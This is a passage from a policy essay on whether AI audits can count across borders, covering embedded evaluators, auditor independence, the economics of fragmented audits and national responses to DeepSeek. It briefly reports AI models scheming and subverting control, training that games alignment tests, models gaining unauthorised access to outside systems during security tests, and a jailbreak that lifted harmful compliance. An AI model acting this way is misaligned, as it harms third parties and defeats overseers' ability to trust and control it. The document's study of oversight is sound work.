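Bilateral testing is also compatible with leaving audits to each country. In late 2024, under the previous administration, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published their findings. The White House's September 2026 request was about who should test first, and the official who defended it still expected the US to share models with partners later.

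Kratsios also announced an industry-led initiative for AI agent standards. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports that the US signed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, alongside China and the EU, although it had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement a year earlier. In June, State Department official Jacob Helberg proposed partnerships among free-market economies under the name "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

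The G20 ministers went somewhat further on testing, encouraging members to advance the science of measuring AI and recognising that AI could help governments compare safety data and "minimize duplicative testing" across many sectors. A government that accepted a foreign laboratory's data on this basis would be practising limited mutual recognition, but would still decide for itself whether to allow the product.

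## The case for independent auditors whose findings count everywhere

A government can also use a foreign auditor's findings without an agreement with that auditor's government. Supporters of a worldwide auditing profession want AI auditors to adopt their own rules on competence, access and independence, and to earn the respect of regulators, courts and customers everywhere. They expect this to happen sooner than a treaty, because an auditor can start work as soon as a developer signs a contract.

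Supporters of independent auditors often point to financial auditing. A pension fund in Nairobi that buys shares in an American company relies on an audit by a private firm it has never dealt with. An independent board writes the International Standards on Auditing, and by its own count more than 130 jurisdictions use them or have committed to doing so. No treaty created this system, but governments still license the auditors who work in their territory, and most countries require large companies by law to hire one.

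AI evaluators already work across companies and borders on a small scale. METR, a non-profit in California that measures what AI systems can do and how dangerous they are, began a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and that model's unedited reasoning, along with private information about how the company used and monitored AI. In November Apollo Research, an evaluator founded in London, announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. Neither project needed an intergovernmental agreement.

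### What the auditors would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* contains the most detailed design for such a profession. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, wrote it with 47 others, including staff of METR and Apollo Research. Both organisations would be obvious candidates to carry out the audits.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the model; theft of the model or of users' data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. For each, they would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at computing hardware and decision-making as well as software, and at models the company uses only internally.

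Audits differ in how much confidence they deserve, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor needs more private information, relies less on the company's word, and assesses risks across the whole company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 3 the auditor would assume even less, and at level 4 the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter.

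Suppose the developer of the medication assistant claims that it repeats its safety tests after every update. A level 1 auditor might read the written procedure and a few sets of results. A level 2 auditor might compare the test records with a full list of updates and interview the engineers who ran the tests. A level 4 auditor would also need reliable records of how the developer used all its computing power, to be sure it was not training an undeclared version on other computers. Governments that deeply distrust each other would probably want level 4 audits to support a treaty, and those audits still need years of research.

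The deeper an audit goes, the more access it needs to the model's internals, the training process, internal records and staff. The proposal would protect trade secrets by letting only some members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could also summarise documents that the company cannot share directly. The company's board and, in some cases, regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

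*Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that could punish poor work by withdrawing an auditor's accreditation. A government would have final approval over its standards, which would give the body legitimacy. If only the US government approved them, regulators in Kenya or the EU would have little reason to accept the auditors' findings as evidence. For the findings to count everywhere, several governments would have to approve the standards or recognise the accreditation, perhaps through existing accreditation networks. Governments would still have to agree on who is competent to audit, but that should be easier than agreeing on an AI law.

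### Evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using an unreleased model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo cites an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

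In September 2026 the heads of several frontier companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and have access close to an employee's. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, responded on 18 September with an open letter on how to make such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency.

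AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions. A developer must not own or govern its evaluators, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find. It should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board and publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The developer may redact a report only within a time limit, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and public safety. It may not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding must be secure enough to continue after such conclusions. Evaluators need the same access as the senior employees who assess risk for the company, including private conversations with staff,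 although the developer can withhold customers' sensitive data.

The Forum had already written AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist. Bak-Coleman (2026) quotes several of its tests in a critical review, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. One test is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Another is that the evaluator disclosed potential conflicts of interest, including whether any of its staff also worked for the developer or a direct competitor at the time. METR, the non-profit Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters of AEF-1.

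A common checklist could help foreign regulators even though no law requires it. If every evaluator published a completed one, an official in Nairobi could compare two reports on the same model and see which evaluator had closer ties to the developer. Frequent reports would also help. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns.

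### Testing what developers claim

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising embedded evaluations around developers' own safety claims. Evaluators would try to verify or falsify these claims and report the results publicly. The principles deal with scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend.

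A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. An evaluator who finds one unmonitored use has disproved the claim, whatever the law in the evaluator's country. Regulators elsewhere can use that finding too, which makes such claims a fairly good basis for audits that cross borders, although a cautious company may claim very little.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI will test whether the approach works in practice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions for the pilot about attempts by a model to subvert its own or its successors' alignment or control: whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses its models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind them. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions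 and limits of its work.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that companies' claims are precise enough to audit and thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests, so an auditor could confirm the scores and still know little about the risk.

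### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's review of a report by Anthropic shows what an outside auditor can do under these conditions. The report, published in August 2026, covered February to July and ran to 186 pages, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog. Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

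Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on eight numbered claims. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment the company knows about. These claims are more structured than Cotra's criticism suggests, but words such as "unlikely" make them hard to disprove.

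METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but did not alter its conclusions.

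METR thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk low. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgment mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. This matters because capabilities grow with every generation of models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of some examples the company had left out of the public version.

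A regulator in Kenya who read only Anthropic's public report would therefore have formed too favourable a view, which METR's review would have corrected. This is evidence that outside auditors are valuable. However, METR could not establish from one document whether Anthropic had described its own systems accurately, so its review would probably rank near the bottom of the four assurance levels.

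METR had far more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The company shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

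This time Anthropic did use its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Greater access made METR's conclusions better informed, but the redactions made them harder for anyone else to check.

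Outside evaluators can also help by prompting a company to recheck its own work. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity.

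### Conflicts of interest

A foreign regulator who cannot see the evidence has to trust the auditor, and several critics think today's evaluators have not earned that trust. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the funding and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's members. Many of these members have received money from charities connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with donations and careers and has long funded work on AI risk. Some of the billionaires behind those charities also invest in AI companies, and people move between the companies, the charities and the evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if a charity with similar links to BP and Shell funded the inspectors reviewing those companies.

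His map of connections cannot show that money or friendship changed any particular finding. He argues that independence depends partly on how things look to a reasonable outsider, and METR uses much the same test. Under its policy, staff consider whether an unaffiliated person who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less.

Bak-Coleman found more specific gaps in AEF-1. The checklist covers whether an evaluator currently works for the developer, but not whether they recently left the company or hope to join it. During METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. American accountants' code of ethics would have required that person to leave the audit. The journal *PNAS* asks its contributors about competing interests from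 the previous four years, so this gap would be easy to close.

A second gap in AEF-1 is that it bars the developer under review from controlling its evaluator but does not bar a rival developer from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the work. Nothing public shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The standard also does not adequately address an evaluator's fear of losing future access if it writes a harsh report.

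Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the rules for accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

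Concern about evaluators' independence has reached the White House. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that some officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. For example, one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

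METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, and that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended. METR itself disclosed the job talks at Anthropic. Others point out that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models. Apollo Research removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of that organisation.

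METR has also been willing to contradict a company that gives it access. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, about an earlier report from February 2026, said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. These replies make deliberate favouritism look unlikely. They are less convincing on access, because the developer still decides which evaluators get access and for how long, and even scrupulous evaluators know this.

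The White House accord of September 2026 does little to settle who counts as independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it calls for outside assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire a demanding auditor and another could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, and both could say they had kept their promise. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business. But the accord does leave these questions open, and the timetable that followed in December did not answer them. California's new rules for auditors would cover some recent job moves, but only from 2029.

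### How public oversight changed financial auditing

American financial auditors once supervised themselves, much as AI evaluators do now. From the late 1970s, the large accounting firms reviewed each other's work every three years under a scheme run by their professional association, which also paid for the scheme's watchdog, the Public Oversight Board. In 2000 an investigation for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, found more than 8,000 breaches of the independence rules at PricewaterhouseCoopers, many by partners who owned shares in companies the firm audited. When the board planned special reviews of how other firms followed those rules, the association's section for these firms refused to pay for them.

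The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services, so it could have lost more than the audit fee by being strict. A month after Enron filed for bankruptcy, the rival firm Deloitte completed its regular review of Andersen and gave it a passing report. Auditors had standards, reviewers and a code of ethics, but the reviewers were competitors who would face the same kind of review.

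Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its standards, and a compulsory fee, mostly on listed companies, funds its work. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year and can fine or ban auditors. The act also bars auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. Public oversight therefore added binding penalties and inspectors not paid by the profession, neither of which AEF-1 can provide.

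The inspections seem to have helped. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that investors reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more. The board also oversees foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, but some governments, including China's for many years, kept its inspectors out. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

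Public oversight did not end misconduct in auditing. In 2017 KPMG discovered that some of its partners had obtained confidential lists of the audits the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board planned to inspect. The information came from people who had left the board for KPMG and from a board employee who wanted a job there. KPMG later paid a $50 million penalty. Staff moves can corrupt a public inspector as well as a private auditor, so an AI oversight body would also need waiting periods before its staff could join the firms it inspects.

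The Federation of American Scientists proposes going further than the PCAOB, which leaves companies to choose their own financial auditors. A federal clearinghouse would assign accredited auditors to AI developers and finance the system through fees from companies that opt in. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing the next contract if they wrote a harsh report. But developers could stay out unless Congress made participation compulsory.

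The clearinghouse would also be an American body, so Kenya would again depend on Washington to supervise the people who examine its nurses' medication assistant. Financial regulators have partly dealt with this problem through joint inspections. The PCAOB often inspects foreign audit firms together with their home regulators, and an AI clearinghouse could invite inspectors from the countries that rely on its auditors. Those governments would still need to negotiate the terms, but the auditors could start work in the meantime.

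## Does fragmentation make audits weaker, or only more expensive?

Ten national AI audits plainly cost more than one, but nobody seems to have measured directly whether they also find less. People who want audits to count abroad often assume that separate national audits protect the public less well than coordinated ones would. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, states that regulatory fragmentation hinders governance because it creates inconsistent requirements. Like much of the literature, it bases this claim on how the rules differ.

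Fragmentation could weaken audits in five ways. Every country's rules might miss the same danger, so that nobody checks for it, or auditors in several countries might all run the same test. The few people who can do audits might have to split their time among too many. A country might not share what it learns, and a developer might go wherever the checks are easiest.

### What a second and third audit add

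Let p be the chance that one audit finds a particular flaw in a model. If k audits are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − p)^k, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.5, one audit finds the flaw 50 percent of the time and three audits find it 87.5 percent of the time.

The formula works only if the audits differ. If auditors in Illinois, the EU and South Korea ask the same model the same 1,000 questions, they will nearly always get the same result, and the chance of finding the flaw stays near 50 percent no matter how many governments ask for the test. Real audits are probably neither identical nor fully independent. If auditors succeed or fail together on half of all flaws and work independently on the other half, three audits find a flaw about 69 percent of the time.

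It also matters who hears about the result. With three countries that each run one audit at p = 0.5, the possibilities are:

| Tests | Findings | Chance that some auditor finds the flaw | Chance that a given country knows of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Shared | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Different | Kept at home | 87.5% | 50% |
| Identical | Shared | About 50% | About 50% |
| Identical | Kept at home | About 50% | About 50% |

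Governments therefore benefit from one another's audits only if they run different tests and share the findings. If only one of the three countries runs an audit and it keeps the findings to itself, the other two governments learn nothing.

When one government doesn't tell others about a flaw it has found, people in those other countries may still benefit if the developer fixes it for every user. Secrecy between governments does the most damage when the developer disputes the finding, fixes the problem in only one market, or has something to hide.

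The formula also treats expert time as unlimited. Suppose there are 30 weeks of it to spend on one model. Each team needs five weeks to arrange access and learn the system, and each week of testing after that has a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw. One team with all 30 weeks can test for 25 weeks and finds the flaw 93 percent of the time. Three teams with ten weeks each can test for a total of 15 weeks and find it 79 percent of the time. Ten teams with three weeks each run out of time before they can start testing.

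So splitting the work can make audits weaker, but a single team may have a blind spot. If there is a one-in-three chance that a team's methods cannot detect the flaw at all, and the teams' blind spots are unrelated, one team and three teams are equally likely to find the flaw, at about 62 percent. If the chance of a blind spot is higher, three teams do better. These numbers are invented. A real comparison would require measuring how long auditors take to get started and how often they overlook the same things.

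Computer security gives a rough idea of how much different testers' findings overlap. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 software exploits that relied on undisclosed flaws, and estimated that outsiders found and disclosed only about 5.7 percent of such flaws within a year. If the findings of people who test AI models overlap that little, a second audit with its own methods would mostly find new problems. Findings probably overlap far more when auditors use the same legal checklist.

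### Gaps between rules, and work done twice

Audits of AI hiring tools can leave gaps and repeat work at the same time. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) considers an employer that buys a CV-reading program from one vendor and an applicant-ranking program from another. The first vendor may have an audit that satisfies New York City, which requires a comparison of selection rates across demographic groups. The second may have documents for Colorado, which requires an impact assessment but names no metric. No regulation explains how to combine the audit with the impact assessment.

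If one vendor's program garbles the names of foreign universities and another's then marks those applicants down for having no degree, each vendor could pass its own audit while the employer rejects qualified immigrants. A vendor that sells in New York City, Colorado and the EU may also have to test for bias under different definitions of fairness, and could satisfy one while failing another. New York City and Colorado are in the same country, so an international agreement might not help with this at all.

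A single law can leave similar gaps. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI components work together, points out that the EU AI Act gives little guidance on where in a system an audit should take place or who should take part. Poorer countries may not have a regulator yet, and the standard tests may be in the wrong languages, as *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) reports from work in the global South. Fragmentation does not cause all of these gaps, since Kenya would still lack a testing institute even if every other country adopted identical laws.

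The evidence on cost is thin. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), estimates the cost of complying with the EU act at about €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. The figure probably comes from a 2021 study for the European Commission, which modelled how long each duty would take and arrived at €29,277 before the act was final. The estimate covers compliance with one law, and much of the money would go to record-keeping and testing that a careful company does anyway.

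Fragmentation adds the cost of complying with each law after the first. If ten countries each had rules like the EU's and a company could reuse none of its work, it would pay €293,000 a year for one system. If it could reuse 80 percent, it would pay about €82,000. Nobody seems to have measured how much companies can reuse. *Global AI Regulations for FAIR and Ethics in High-Risk Use Cases* (2026) suggests that the share is low, because companies rarely have evidence of compliance in a form that another country's regulator can use, and the EU, China and the United States ask for it at different stages. But the paper compares legal texts, and companies' accounts might show that they can reuse more.

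### Scarce experts and private findings

Almost everyone who writes about AI auditing agrees that there are too few auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance, along with specialists in subjects such as biological and nuclear weapons. AI evaluation experts consulted for *Audit Cards* (2025) said that an audit's quality depends greatly on the auditor, and that people mostly judge evaluators informally, by reputation and past work. This puts a foreign regulator at a disadvantage, because a reputation among specialists in San Francisco or London may mean little to an official in Nairobi.

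These are the views of a small group of insiders. They support the claim that good auditors are scarce, but not the claim that national rules waste auditors' time. Showing the second would require a record of how many hours auditors spend repeating work for different governments.

There is better evidence that findings are not shared across jurisdictions. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 how many safety incidents they had had, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The incidents had already made headlines around the world, but the Commission, despite its formal powers, still had to ask the developers whether they had affected the EU.

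National borders are only part of the reason most governments learn little from audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that outside assessments usually take place under individually negotiated contracts with strict confidentiality, and that developers sometimes do not disclose who the evaluators were. Most governments would learn as little from a single global audit under such a contract as they do from ten national ones.

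### An index of 24 countries

One recent attempt to measure governments' capacity is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026), from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. Researchers from China and the University of Cambridge jointly led the work. They looked for public evidence on 22 indicators in 24 countries, up to 31 August 2026, and placed each country in one of five tiers for each indicator. The top two tiers count as "relatively stable arrangements".

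Fewer than 30 percent of the countries (at most seven) reached those tiers for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders. A similarly low share did so for warning other countries about AI risks and holding joint exercises. About a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Fewer than 40 percent had them for red-teaming and safety audits, which supports the complaint that expertise is scarce.

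The recognition indicator measures something narrower than its name suggests. To reach the second tier, a country needs a record of AI-related joint investigations or similar cooperation with other countries, a ruling or decision against a foreign AI provider, and either a way to handle cross-border complaints or a review of foreign services. It does not need to have joined an international accreditation arrangement, so it could score well without accepting any foreign audits. A country whose accreditation body has joined the arrangement could still land in the bottom tier if it has done nothing else on the list.

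The index also depends on what governments publish, and the World Internet Conference warns that failing to find evidence of an arrangement does not prove that it is missing. Kenya is not among the 24 countries. The index shows that few governments have set up systems for sharing and enforcement, which makes the "kept at home" rows of the table above more realistic than the others. More importantly, it does not count flaws found or harms prevented, so it cannot show how many dangerous flaws get through as a result.

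### Do developers choose the easiest regime?

Companies often warn that strict rules will drive them away. OpenAI has argued that "regulatory arbitrage", choosing the most convenient legal regime, will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports this warning and disputes the belief behind it, that countries must give up safety oversight to keep pace. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) warns that arbitrage could occur even inside the EU, between the national schemes in which companies try out AI products under a regulator's supervision. Both warnings are predictions, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in its own.

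A developer gains little by moving abroad if the law still covers the products it offers in the jurisdiction it left, as the EU act does. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), some scholars see this as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding regulation by relocating. Others consider thresholds based on computing power easy to game. A developer that stopped training just short of 10²⁶ operations would escape the strictest American state laws without relocating.

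A developer can also keep its model out of a strict market without relocating. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, the best measurement of how often this happens, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of the models in the EU and 7 percent in the UK, relative to the American release. Meta's rate in the EU was about 26 percent. People in the EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, although European developers could build applications with it from the start.

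GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market.

The study is careful, but it mostly measures the effect of privacy law. It ended before the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, and Figueiredo (2026) reports that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers. They also had to infer companies' motives from public sources. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected companies of slowing their releases to make a political point. Sometimes a company changes its behaviour instead of leaving. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* describes how X agreed to stop training Grok on EU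 users' public posts after the Irish data protection authority took it to court.

Even a clear rise in delays would not show that audits had become weaker. If a developer keeps a model out of the EU, Europeans lose access to a product, but the audits are no less rigorous. A lenient audit in one country endangers others mainly when they accept it in place of their own, or when the model can harm them without being sold there, as OpenAI's agent did in Australia. Keeping audits separate reduces the risk from mutual recognition but does little about harm from models sold only elsewhere, which is a stronger reason to worry about lax audits in a developer's home country.

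Governments might also weaken their own rules to attract developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile had drafted broad bills with compulsory duties, while places with more developed AI industries tended to prefer voluntary measures. Those places may be lenient because they fear losing developers, but countries with no large developers may also have fewer people lobbying against a bill. The study leaves open whether strict rules and a strong AI industry tend to exclude each other.

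### One chatbot, many decisions

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and governments soon had to decide how to respond to its chatbot. According to its privacy policy, the company stored users' requests and uploaded files in China. Italy acted first, on 28 January, according to Fortune (2025). Claims Journal's *Government Regulators Increase Scrutiny of DeepSeek for Security and Privacy* (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Governments, Regulators Increase Scrutiny of Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek* (2026) collected the decisions that followed.

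| Country | When, in 2025 | Decision | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January | Blocked the app nationwide | Too little information about its use of personal data |
| France | January | Privacy regulator planned to question the company | Possible privacy risks |
| Taiwan | February | Banned it in government departments | Security |
| Australia | February | Banned it from government systems and devices | National security |
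| South Korea | February | Blocked it on government devices, then suspended new downloads until late April | Collection of user data; failure to follow some privacy rules |
| Germany | June | Asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores | Data safety |
| Czech Republic | July | Banned it in public administration | Data security |

The governments behind these seven decisions were answering different questions about DeepSeek. Italy's regulator wanted to know what happened to ordinary users' data. Australia's home affairs department was protecting government computers, and ordered agencies to remove every DeepSeek product they found, as Digital Rights Monitor reports. A government can reasonably ban an app from its own offices and let everyone else use it.

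The differences within Europe are harder to explain this way, because Italy, France and Germany apply the same data protection regulation. Italy blocked the app, France began by asking questions, and Germany turned to the app stores almost five months after Italy acted. The privacy regulators also examined many of the same issues, so one joint investigation could probably have saved them some work.

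On the other hand, separate action had a benefit that a single slow investigation might have lost. Italy could act without waiting for other countries, and its decision alerted other governments within days. In South Korea, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had failed to take some of the privacy rules into account, and regulators elsewhere could have used that admission in their own inquiries.

The reported reasons all concerned data and security, not how well the model resisted misuse. CAISI tested that and published its results at the end of September 2025, after all seven governments had acted. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Any government could use these figures without an agreement with Washington, though some would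 want a second opinion on an American government test of a Chinese rival. A ban on the app does not cover copies of DeepSeek's openly published weights.

### What would settle the question

Comparing more laws will not show whether fragmented audits miss more flaws. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, score the policies of eight jurisdictions in detail, but state that their method does not estimate how well enforcement works or what the policies achieve. Even under a single law, practice can fall far short of what the law requires. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. When the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found that about a third of the summaries it looked for did not exist.

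Researchers could learn much more from audits that overlap. Suppose one country's audit finds 20 flaws in a model, another's finds 15, and ten are in both reports. Biologists' method for estimating animal populations from repeated catches would multiply 20 by 15 and divide by ten, giving an estimate of about 30 flaws. This estimate is too low if the auditors tend to miss the same flaws. Together the auditors have found 25, including five that the second audit added. If 14 flaws had been in both reports, the second audit would have added only one, and its critics could fairly call it a waste. Estimating the total this way also requires regulators to describe flaws in the same way and let researchers see both reports, which few do now.

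An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could plant known flaws in copies of a model, as Anthropic did with its four audit teams, and keep the total number of expert hours the same in every trial. Some trials would give all the hours to one team. Others would split them among several teams, which would follow one checklist or choose their own methods, with or without seeing each other's findings. If one large team consistently found more flaws than several small teams that shared their results, fragmentation would be making audits weaker. If the small teams found as many or more, the stronger complaint would be that findings are kept secret. The experiment could be fairly cheap, since it needs no new law and only one willing developer.

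In the United States, federal and state supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a schedule set in advance, so a bank cannot choose the more lenient one for its next examination. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation to compare how the two treated the same bank under the same rules. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did, and banks failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient. If Illinois and another state assigned two audit firms to the same AI developers in alternate years, researchers could make a similar comparison, although with about five frontier developers they would need many years of data.

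Studying relocation requires a different research design. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) examines whether sales of new cryptocurrencies shifted to Europe after July 2017, when the US securities regulator signalled that its laws could apply to them. AI researchers could look for a similar shift in release dates, training locations and model sizes after August 2026, when the Commission gained its power to fine, and again after January 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. They would need to start collecting data before January 2028, because a developer that trains a model just under a threshold has no duty to disclose how close it came.

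## Do tests give the same result in different hands and languages?

If Kenya accepts Singapore's finding that a medication assistant answers 970 of 1,000 dosing questions correctly, it assumes that a Kenyan laboratory would get about the same number. If a Kenyan laboratory put the same questions to the same model and counted 900 correct answers, one laboratory might have made a mistake, or both might have worked carefully but used slightly different settings. Government institutes have made several such comparisons since 2024 and have repeatedly found gaps this large.

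Most of the evidence comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The members adopted its current name in December 2025 and made the UK their coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

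The Network has run three joint exercises. The first was a trial run with ordinary exam-style questions, which the Network describes in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The second tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report on it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The third was about agents, and Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

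| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
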